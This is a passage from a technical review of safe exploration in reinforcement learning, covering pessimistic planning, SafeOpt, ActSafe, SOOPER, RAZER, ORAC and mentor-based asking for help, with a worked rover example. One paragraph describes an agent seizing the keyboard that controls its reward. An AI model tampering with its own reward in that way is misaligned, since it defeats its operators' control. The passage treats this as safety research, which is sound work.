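In the last task, a car drives along a two-lane road on a grid. It earns a point for each space it moves forward and loses points for entering the ditch or hitting an obstacle, with a larger loss at higher speed. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but they also appear on the road in the test. Agents that planned for the average case almost always drove at full speed, because fast driving on the road had always earned high scores. The pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of their networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and a few such networks are enough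 to influence a policy that plans for the worst.

This caution depended on what the agents had learned in familiar situations. With only 1% of the digits to train on and some noise in the rewards, greater pessimism no longer led to more requests for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help reliably earned a reward of 0.25. With 10%, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and is unsure only about their reward. A rover at the top of a slope may know which outcomes are good or bad but be unsure what its actions will do.

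### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked what a pessimistic agent could guarantee if it had unlimited computing power. Their agent considers a vast set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. To choose a policy, it takes the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and values each policy by its expected reward under the worst of those models.

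Suppose a rover has three leading models, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.08. Route B is worth 6 under the most probable model, 5 under the next and 0 under the last, while route A is worth 4 under all three. With β = 0.85, the rover keeps only the first two models, values route B at 5, the lower of its two values, and takes it. With β = 0.95, the rover must also keep the third model, which lowers route B's value to 0, so it takes route A.

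Such an agent wouldn't explore much, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent sometimes estimates how well the mentor would do in a world drawn at random from its beliefs. If that estimate is sufficiently higher than the pessimistic value of its own plan, it defers to the mentor. It also defers when every plan has a pessimistic value of zero. In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

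The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model, and c is the probability of a "doomed" copy of that model relative to the original. The copy matches the true world until E happens, and from then on the reward in the copy is zero forever.

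The proof relies on this copy making the same predictions as the true model until E happens, so no evidence before then can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the copy therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E at once then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it. For example, if the mentor wouldn't drive the rover into a crater, a sufficiently pessimistic rover probably won't either.

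Cohen and Hutter also sketch an informal application to an agent that might seize control of its own reward. The agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on what someone types at a particular keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would bring very high reward if the keyboard determines it, but very low reward if the operators' satisfaction does, so a pessimistic agent that takes both hypotheses seriously would leave the keyboard alone.

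The guarantee can require a β very close to 1. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and the doomed copy is a thousand times less probable, 95% assurance requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would raise the true model's probability and lower the required β. The theorem also applies to good and bad events alike, so an agent that never causes anything unprecedented will avoid discoveries as well as disasters.

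In an online post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen acknowledged that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe "might never learn to be particularly superhuman" and that its usefulness is unclear. The full agent is also impossible to compute, and practical approximations might lose the guarantees. The paper includes a somewhat more hopeful, informal argument that people often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those. That seems plausible for β = 0.99, but it is little evidence that an agent that needs β = 0.9999995 would be useful.

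### Caution about the policy itself

An agent can also be uncertain about its own policy. If a policy network was trained on few examples of a situation, a tiny change to its parameters may make it behave quite differently there, which suggests that the data don't determine what it should do. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to this uncertainty while the agent is still exploring.

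An ordinary training step computes which change to the parameters would most improve performance, and makes it. SHAPO first moves a short distance in the opposite direction, to a policy that performs worse. It computes the best change from there, then applies it to the original policy. Mani and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this worse policy is the most probable one in the low-performing tail of the distribution over possible true policies.

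This changes how much the agent learns from rare actions. In a simple case that the researchers analyse with their setting, an action three standard deviations from the policy's usual choice influences the update about 30% more than normal if it turns out badly and about 24% less if it turns out well. One lucky result therefore doesn't quickly make the agent favour a risky action.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing methods on four simulated tasks, such as reaching a goal around hazards and running without falling. It improved safety, performance or both, and made episodes with very high safety penalties less common. SHAPO learns from accidents in a simulator, so it reduces later accidents but doesn't prevent the first. It is a compromise between caution and exploration, whereas a purely pessimistic method would not try an uncertain action.

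### When caution prevents its own correction

The obvious objection to pessimism is that an agent that avoids everything uncertain never gathers the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Its preference for a worse option can even strengthen over time. If route A brings in 5 a day on average, with the same measurement error as before, its pessimistic score rises from 4 to 4.8 over a hundred days as the rover's estimate becomes more certain. Route B's score stays at 0, even if the route is really worth 6, because the rover never tries it.

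Yu and colleagues reply that model errors can usefully drive exploration when the agent can learn from the results, but can be harmful when it can't, as with a fixed data set. If the rover must choose a policy today and will never update it, a drive on route B has no value as an experiment. A similar argument applies when no safe test exists, since a stranded rover can't use what it has learned. Theorists have proved results on both the need for caution in such cases and its limits.

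An agent that cannot collect new data has no reason to keep its exploration bonus, but subtracting a penalty requires the further argument that planners exploit overestimates. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges the need for penalties, using an example with two slot machines. The data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty plays that machine forever. The paper's agent instead trains on many plausible models and maximises its average reward across them. It learns to try the unknown machine briefly after deployment and keep whichever is better. It loses a little reward if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

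On 12 standard data sets of simulated walking and running, this agent scored 80.1 on average, close to the 83.6 of the best penalised method. Adding a small penalty made little difference to the average, and a heavy one cut it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on one hopping task a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. Across a wider set of 33 data sets, the agent did relatively well on low-quality data, where the recorded behaviour left much room for improvement. It did worse on data that showed fairly competent behaviour in a narrow range of situations, ranking among the best methods on only 3 of 15 such sets. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids penalties, arguing that pessimism may stop an agent from generalising.

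These results weaken the case for penalising every uncertain action, but they don't support trusting the model everywhere. Ni and colleagues still end each imagined run when the uncertainty exceeds anything in the data. Their agent must also be able to try the unknown machine after deployment and survive a bad result. Fixed data alone therefore doesn't fully justify pessimism, because a deployed agent can often adapt, but the argument from irreversible mistakes is unaffected.

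In his later post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen accepts that an agent can't act if every action might plausibly end badly. He calls this a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one, which is true of a rover that stays parked but less true of a car that stops on a motorway. He suggests reducing the problem by making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about everything else.

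## The case for being curious about reward and cautious about harm

Cohen suggested making an agent pessimistic about a few selected questions and neutral about the rest. Other researchers have built agents that use the same uncertainty estimate to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about harm, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. A rover that overestimates the value of the rocks on a route loses a day and then corrects its estimate, but it may be destroyed if it underestimates the danger.

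The simplest version sets a threshold h and counts any reward below it as harm. The agent takes the action with the highest optimistic score, μ(x) + k σ(x), but considers only actions that satisfy

μ(x) − k σ(x) ≥ h

Suppose h is 1, because a drive that brings in less than 1 usually means the rover got stuck. With k = 2, route A's range is 4 to 6 and route B's is 0 to 8. Route B has the higher optimistic score, but its range extends below 1, so the rule excludes it and the rover takes route A. Detecting the steep slope wouldn't change this, since it would only lower route B's pessimistic score further.

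Like a purely pessimistic rover, this one never learns whether route B is safe, so it needs another source of information about that route.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm on which much of the later work builds. SafeOpt chooses repeatedly from a list of options, such as settings for a machine or treatments for a patient, and every option it tries must have a true value of at least h. It needs at least one option known to be safe at the start. It also needs similar options to have similar values, so that a Gaussian process can model them, and a known limit L on how fast the value can change.

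The limit L allows SafeOpt to certify options it has never tried. If reward changes by at most 1 per 100 metres and route A earns at least 4, any track within 300 metres of route A must earn at least 1. In general, an option x′ enters the safe set if some option x already in the set satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h

Within the safe set, SafeOpt looks for two kinds of option:

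- Maximisers might be the best safe option. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
- Expanders might enlarge the set. If an expander turned out to be as good as its upper bound allows, SafeOpt could certify at least one new option.

In each round, SafeOpt tries whichever maximiser or expander has the widest range of plausible values.

Engineers rarely know L, so Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies an option if its own lower confidence bound is above h, and they note that in practice one can use this test alone. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used only this test, without L, to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone. The most uncertain settings usually lay on the boundary of the safe set, so choosing the setting with the widest range tended to expand the set.

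Suppose the rover uses this variant and can visit a short stretch of ground much like the ground on route B, with a predicted reward of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The stretch's range is 1.1 to 3.9, so it is safe. It can't be the best option, because route A earns at least 4, but it is an expander because measuring its reward would help predict route B's. Its range is wider than route A's (2.8 against 2), so SafeOpt sends the rover there, even though it will probably lose half a day's reward by going.

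Suppose also that the values of the stretch and route B have a correlation of 0.8, and that one drive measures the stretch exactly. The variance formula for Gaussian processes then multiplies route B's standard deviation by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, reducing it from 2 to 1.2. If the stretch's measured value is 2.5, as expected, route B's predicted reward stays at 4 and its range narrows to between 1.6 and 6.4. The whole range is now above 1, so route B enters the safe set. Its upper bound is still above route A's, so the rover drives it the next day. If the measured value had been less than about 2.2, the bottom of route B's range would have stayed below 1 and the rover would have avoided it.

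A rover using only the simple rule would never have driven the stretch, because route A always had the higher optimistic score. Sui and colleagues, who call the simple rule Safe-UCB, compared it with SafeOpt on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each. SafeOpt found better options on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it ignored options with rewards just above the threshold, and trying those was the only way to expand the safe set. The ordinary upper confidence bound rule found even better options than SafeOpt, but it tried some that were below the threshold.

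Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds one nearly as good as the best it could safely reach. This guarantee holds only if the model's confidence bands are right. SafeOpt will also never find an excellent option surrounded by options that are actually unsafe, because no chain of safe tests leads to it.

The researchers also tested the algorithms on two sets of real records. In the first, a set of film ratings, the algorithms had to avoid recommending films that a user had rated below the overall average. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all met this requirement, but the ordinary upper confidence bound's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. The second set recorded 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can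 be painful and slow recovery. In both tests, SafeOpt explored much of the safe set and rarely chose anything unsafe, but it had little advantage over Safe-UCB. People given a similar search task behave much as SafeOpt predicts.

### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but a rover has to drive to a location before testing it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* therefore requires that the location be safe and also that the rover be able to reach it and return from it through safe locations.

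*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) adapts this approach to a rover with little computing power. The rover measures safety separately from scientific value, so harm no longer has to be defined as a low reward. It keeps one map of locations that are safe even under the most pessimistic estimate and another of locations that are safe under the most optimistic one. It travels only within the first map, where it heads for locations bordering ground that appears only on the second, starting with the one whose safety is most uncertain. When little uncertainty remains within the first map, it begins to pursue scientific value, judging each location by the upper bound on its value.

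The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead estimate each location's safety as a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same small amount of computation however long the rover has been driving. On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, their method found nearly three times as many safe locations as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no safety violations. It assumes that the only uncertainty is about the ground and that the result of each move is known exactly, which isn't true if the rover's wheels might slip.

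### Certifying whole policies

An agent that is unsure what its actions will do can certify policies, rather than places, as safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assigns each harmful event a cost, such as 1 for a collision, and sets a limit on the expected total cost of an attempt. A policy is in the safe set if it stays within that limit under every plausible model.

ActSafe begins with a fixed number of attempts in which it ignores the task and chooses safe policies that lead through the situations where its model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, fewer plausible models predict disaster, so more policies qualify as safe. ActSafe then searches this larger set for the policy with the most reward.

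The researchers tested whether the pessimism was necessary by removing it. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart, with ten attempts for exploration. The full method never broke the safety limits. A version that judged safety by the average model alone did break them, as did an older exploration method with no safety rule. All three methods sought out uncertainty, so the difference in safety came from the pessimism about harm. The full method also ended with a lower reward than the other two, because it excluded policies that were probably safe but might not have been.

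ActSafe was less consistently safe on harder tasks, in which a simulated robot had to navigate using camera images. A neural network with random starting weights can't predict what is dangerous, so As and colleagues gave every method 200,000 steps of practice, less than 5% of all the data, in which safety didn't count. Afterwards ActSafe broke the safety limits much less than competing methods and earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. Such a warm-up is harmless in a simulator, but a robot trained without one would need a padded room or constant supervision.

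### SOOPER

ActSafe's opening phase has no limit on how badly the agent performs at its task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate phase by using SOOPER ("Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL"), which pursues reward and information together. SOOPER relies on a cautious fallback policy that keeps within the cost budget but may not achieve much reward. This policy can come from an imperfect simulator or from recorded data. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained it with MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues that penalises uncertainty.

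Before each action, SOOPER asks what would happen if the agent took the action and then followed the fallback for the rest of the attempt. Its pessimistic estimate of the cost is the expected sum, over all those steps, of

predicted cost + λ × uncertainty

with later steps counting for slightly less. SOOPER adds the cost that the agent has already incurred. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. If not, the fallback takes over until the end of the attempt.

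Suppose the rover has a limit of 10 points of wear per drive and has already accumulated 3. Taking a shortcut and then following the fallback is predicted to cause 4 more, and the uncertainty along the way adds up to 1.5. With λ = 2, the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the rover switches to the fallback. If later drives cut the uncertainty to 0.5 without changing the predicted wear, the total falls to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and the rover takes the shortcut.

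In principle, the agent should calculate the cost under the worst plausible model, but searching for that model is too hard. Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised cost is never lower than this worst-case cost if λ is large enough. The argument is similar to the one behind MOPO, but it gives an upper bound on harm instead of a lower bound on reward.

SOOPER trains its main policy on runs simulated by the learned model, where accidents do no damage. The agent maximises reward plus the exploration bonus from SOMBRL. A simulated run ends as soon as the cost check would trigger the fallback, and the agent then receives the reward the fallback would earn under the worst plausible model. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can do better within the budget. The researchers also tested a version without these early endings, which lacked this signal, on two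 tasks, and its costs stayed high on both.

SOOPER's safety theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every attempt. The proof assumes that the fallback meets the budget at the start. It then shows that after each action that passes the check, the agent can switch to the fallback on the next step and still finish within the budget. This holds even when the agent takes actions that the fallback would never take.

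The theorem assumes that

- random disturbances follow a bell curve,
- the system's behaviour, the reward and the cost change no faster than known limits,
- a known kernel can describe the system's behaviour,
- the fallback stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and
- the model is calibrated, so the true system always lies within its confidence bands.

Under the fourth assumption, safety depends largely on whoever supplies the fallback. Wendl and colleagues did find some room for error in the first assumption. They added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum command to the agent's commands. Such errors don't fit the theory, but SOOPER still stayed within its limits.

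A second theorem bounds SOOPER's regret after N attempts by a multiple of

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per attempt tends to zero. The comparison is with the best policy that respects the budget. Some of the regret is the ordinary cost of learning. The rest comes from false alarms, when the fallback interrupts a policy that was actually safe, and these become rarer as the model improves. The theory of ActSafe covers only the policy it ends with, so it allows any amount of lost reward along the way.

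SOOPER and ActSafe limit the expected cost, which is weaker than SafeOpt's limit on every trial. With a budget of 10, a policy with a 1% chance of doing 1,000 points of damage is acceptable, because its expected cost is 10. That is a serious weakness if 1,000 points would destroy the rover. The theorems also assume that the agent is reset after every attempt. Wendl and colleagues list limits on individual states and learning without resets as open problems.

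The simulated experiments covered five tasks, including walking robots and driving around obstacles. The researchers trained each fallback in a simulator with slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let SOOPER learn with the correct physics. SOOPER kept within the budget on all five tasks, and on each it did about as well as or better than every competing method that kept within the budget. In a separate test, a fallback that only braked was also safe, but the agent learned more slowly. A fallback that can already roughly do the task helps the agent find where the reward is.

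The strongest evidence comes from a real radio-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The penalty for hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also counted as harm. The car received 60 commands a second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as the fallback, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout. It again improved without exceeding the limit when the researchers used a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. A test of one car on one course provides little evidence about rare accidents, but few methods with a safety theorem have been tested this way on hardware.

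Wendl and colleagues also varied both weights on the pole swing-up task. A larger penalty on cost made the agent keep to the limit more reliably but modestly reduced its reward. A middle value worked best for the bonus, because the agent didn't expand its safe set enough when the bonus was too small and spent too many attempts exploring when it was too large.

### Seeking one kind of uncertainty and avoiding the other

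SOOPER uses only epistemic uncertainty, both for its bonus and for its penalty. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, argue that aleatoric uncertainty should count too, but differently. Their planner, RAZER, imagines many action sequences, as the planner of Chua and colleagues does, and picks the one with the lowest total of

task cost + w₁ × aleatoric uncertainty − w₂ × epistemic uncertainty + safety penalty

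Epistemic uncertainty lowers the total that the planner minimizes, so the planner favors it, while aleatoric uncertainty raises the total because randomness adds risk and offers nothing to learn. The safety penalty applies at every step where the probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a limit δ. Both kinds of uncertainty count towards that probability, because a fall from a cliff does a rover the same damage whether it results from randomness or from gaps in the model's knowledge.

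For example, suppose the model predicts that the rover will pass 3 metres from a cliff edge. Gusts of wind contribute a standard deviation of 1 metre to this distance, and lack of data contributes another 1 metre. The combined standard deviation is 1.41 metres, because variances add, and the probability of going over the edge is about 1.7%. If δ is 1%, the planner incurs the penalty. More data might cut the epistemic part to 0.3 metres. The probability then falls to 0.2% and the planner can use the path. If the planner had counted only the wind, it would have put the probability at 0.1% from the start.

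Vlastelica and colleagues tested the idea in a maze with three bridges over lava. The middle bridge is the shortest, but strong gusts sometimes blow across it. The lower one is longer and has no walls, and the upper one is the longest but has walls. The planner of Chua and colleagues found one way across and stopped exploring. RAZER's epistemic bonus led it to explore much more of the maze. It didn't keep returning to the windy bridge, because the bonus for going there fades once the model has learned how strong the wind is.

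The researchers then gave both planners the same well-trained model. The older planner sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. With a suitable aleatoric penalty, RAZER reached it in up to 96% of runs. With a very large penalty, RAZER became so cautious that it barely moved.

RAZER also kept a simulated runner below a low ceiling much more reliably than the older planner did, while learning its model from scratch. In another task, a four-legged robot leaning forward almost always avoided touching a fragile object, though it reached its targets less accurately. The planner used a correct simulator for that task instead of a learned model, so the result shows that RAZER handles noise well, but not that it handles gaps in what a model has learned. No theorem guarantees RAZER's safety, and its penalty relies on a rough calculation that treats every measurement of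 the robot's state as a separate bell curve.

### Optimism about harm

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that caution about harm can be self-defeating during training. They apply the usual argument for optimism about reward to harm. An agent that overestimates the danger of an action may never try it, and so never discover the mistake.

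Their example is a small maze with two paths to a goal. The long path always has a cost of 4. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the agent can't see the guard. With a 10% chance of a guard, the short path has an average cost of 3.8. But the agent must keep its average cost over the worst 5% of attempts to at most 5, and in those attempts the short path has a cost of 20, so the agent should take the long path.

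An agent that considered only the average cost took the short path in every run. A cautious method, WCSAC, found the long path in three of ten runs. In the other seven, it settled on neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think it had explored the long path too little and overestimated the cost.

Their own method, ORAC, trains several networks to predict cost and uses an optimistic estimate during exploration:

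average predicted cost − β × disagreement

ORAC makes the same kind of optimistic estimate of reward and shifts the agent's actions towards high reward and low cost. It gives cost less weight when its optimistic estimate of cost is below the limit. The shift fades to zero during training, and the agent's final policy is still supposed to satisfy the cautious limit. ORAC found the long path in eight of ten runs. When the chance of a guard was 15%, ORAC succeeded in all ten runs and WCSAC in six.

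The benefits were smaller elsewhere. On two standard navigation tasks, ORAC and WCSAC earned similar rewards, and the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. ORAC scored higher than WCSAC at managing a building's energy use through power cuts (−1,299 against −1,418). Its average cost was slightly higher (630 against 623), but both were below the limit of 720.

If the rover were optimistic about harm, it would judge route B's safety by the top of its range. The top is 8, well above the threshold of 1, so the rover would drive route B on the first morning. Evidence of a steep slope wouldn't stop it, because such evidence raises the top of the range. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a policy that is safe after training.

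### How much harm each method allows during training

These methods make very different promises about the training period.

| Method | Limit during training | What happened in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, from Sui and colleagues | Every trial above the threshold, with high probability | Unsafe choices were rare |
| The rover method of Murali and colleagues | Every step safe, with high probability | No violations |
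| ActSafe, from As and colleagues | Expected cost of each attempt within the limit, with high probability | No costs on the two simple tasks; some violations with camera images, after an unrestricted warm-up |
| SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost of each attempt within the budget, with high probability | Costs within the budget in simulation and on the race car |
| RAZER, from Vlastelica and colleagues | No guarantee, but a large penalty for steps that look too risky | Occasional violations |
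| ORAC, from McCarthy and colleagues | None | The agent can break the limit as often as it needs to |

ORAC can explore freely without doing harm in a simulated maze, where hitting a guard only adds a penalty of 20. It makes sense there to let an agent have accidents early and learn from them. The same approach would be reckless on a real rover, unless the rover was trained in a simulator accurate enough to trust.

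The maze is also weaker evidence against caution than it first appears. WCSAC is cautious about harm, but nothing directs it towards places where it could learn that a path is safer than it looks. Safe-UCB got stuck for much the same reason, and SafeOpt solved that problem with expanders, without becoming less cautious about harm. McCarthy and colleagues compared ORAC only with WCSAC and with a method that ignores rare disasters. SOOPER or ActSafe might have found the long path if given a safe place to start, but the comparison didn't include them.

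Expanders do require something safe to test. The rover could learn about route B only because a safe stretch of similar ground lay within reach. If the correlation between the two had been 0.6 instead of 0.8, the same test would have left route B with a standard deviation of 1.6 and a range of 0.8 to 7.2, just short of the threshold. With no better stretch to try, the rover would stay on route A indefinitely, unless someone who knew the ground gave it more information.

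## The case for asking for help or stopping

A rover that can call an operator who knows the ground doesn't have to choose between risking route B and giving it up. Suppose again that route A is worth exactly 5 points a day, route B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, and the rover has a hundred days left. Calling the operator and waiting for an answer takes up the first day, which loses 5 points. If route B can't trap the rover, trying it is better than asking, because a trial loses only 1 point on average. If route B might trap the rover and the operator would know, asking is better once the chance of a trap exceeds about 0.8%. Asking is also better than staying on route A for good, unless the chance of a trap is above about 90%.

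On this view, an unsure agent should ask a mentor or fall back on a safe option, such as stopping, rather than guess. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent deferred to a mentor when its own plans looked bad enough. Other researchers make asking or stopping the main response to low confidence.

### The coffee robot and the vase

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent deployed in the real world will sooner or later meet situations unlike its training data. Developers can broaden the training, but they can't cover everything. The world also keeps changing, so some situations will arise that weren't possible during training.

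Even a very good agent can't always generalise correctly from its training data. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the counter. Breaking it might be bad, harmless or even desirable, and all three possibilities fit the training data equally well, since the data contain no vases. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the robot lacks information about what the owner wants. Adding vases to the training data would fix this case but not other unfamiliar ones. An optimistic robot could break the vase to see how the owner reacted, but it couldn't undo the damage if the owner wanted the vase intact.

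The example is less convincing for an agent trained on a large share of the internet, because such an agent will have learned that people dislike broken vases. But it still can't work out from general knowledge which of two bank accounts a particular user meant.

Plaut argues that as agents multiply, there won't be enough people to catch these errors by supervising every action, and that people may be too slow to check each action before it happens. A second AI system could check instead, but it might also misjudge new situations. Plaut therefore proposes that the agent itself request supervision when it is uncertain or notices that a situation is unfamiliar, and act cautiously until help arrives. When every option is risky, the supervisor should decide, and may well choose to take the risk.

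### Letting a mentor do the exploring

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that agents that explore thoroughly enough tend to be destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous environments. It then introduces Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor act, and it learns from the result in both cases.

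The probability that Mentee defers depends on how much information it expects to gain. For the coin described earlier, the first flip should yield 0.28 bits. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the next flip should yield 0.06 bits, and after 700 heads in 1,000 it should yield less than a thousandth of a bit, even though its result is still hard to predict. A rule based on information gain therefore doesn't keep calling the mentor when the remaining uncertainty is almost all due to randomness.

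Mentee has beliefs about how the environment works and about what the mentor would do, and it counts information about both. Its probability of deferring is

Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × V(m, k))

Here V(m, k) is Mentee's expected information gain, as calculated k steps ago, from m steps with the mentor in charge. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers, m runs over all whole numbers from 1, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. The weights add up to 1, so the result is never more than 1. Including recent values of V makes Mentee likely to keep deferring long enough to learn things that take several steps to discover.

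Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor goes to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level above zero, it would gain an infinite amount. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy and its own would earn, and it would switch to the mentor's if that were better. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that rewards far enough in the future hardly matter.

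The researchers tested an approximate version on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells dispensed rewards and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, but the result shows that a mentor can be useful even if it knows only what to avoid.

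Mentee's exploration is safe as long as its mentor is, but Mentee can still generalise badly and destroy itself when it follows its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues say they have no guarantee of its overall safety. They also consider letting the mentor veto dangerous actions, which would interfere less with an agent that is otherwise doing well, and they prefer this if the mentor can recognise danger when it comes up. But people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise such a sequence if an agent proposed it.

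### Limiting the total chance of catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff for each action as the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If the payoff is 0.999 on every step, the average is only 0.001 below the maximum, but the product over 1,000 steps is 0.37, so a catastrophe is more likely than not.

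The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

To learn from an answer, the agent has to be able to apply it elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. For a current situation x and an earlier one x′, the difference in payoff is at most

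L × distance from x to x′

where L is a constant. If the operator once steered the rover straight up a 20-degree slope, doing the same on a similar slope of 21 degrees should be nearly as safe.

Even with this assumption, asking occasionally isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent's rate of asking goes to zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe and the agent would almost certainly cause one.

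The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose situations fall evenly along a line from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 never receive an answer, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. Wrong actions have an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

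The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "turn back on any slope steeper than some limit", the VC dimension is 1, because no limit would make the agent turn back on a gentle slope but continue up a steeper one. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking can both go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the same result holds for any sequence of situations.

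The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. On other steps it picks a policy, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action that policy recommends. If the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

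This guarantee covers the total added risk over a run, and that total shrinks as the run gets longer. An agent that expects a longer run sets a stricter standard for similarity and asks more questions, though on a smaller share of its steps. But the agent can only approach the mentor's level of safety. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may do so too and still have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it might be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

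### Earning reward without a second chance

An agent could meet this standard for avoiding catastrophe and still accomplish very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent.

The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and each then continues from the states its own actions lead to. Suppose the first choice leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 at every later step. If the mentor chooses correctly and the agent doesn't, the agent's regret after T steps is about T, and no later action can reduce it. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent can't tell which choice is correct.

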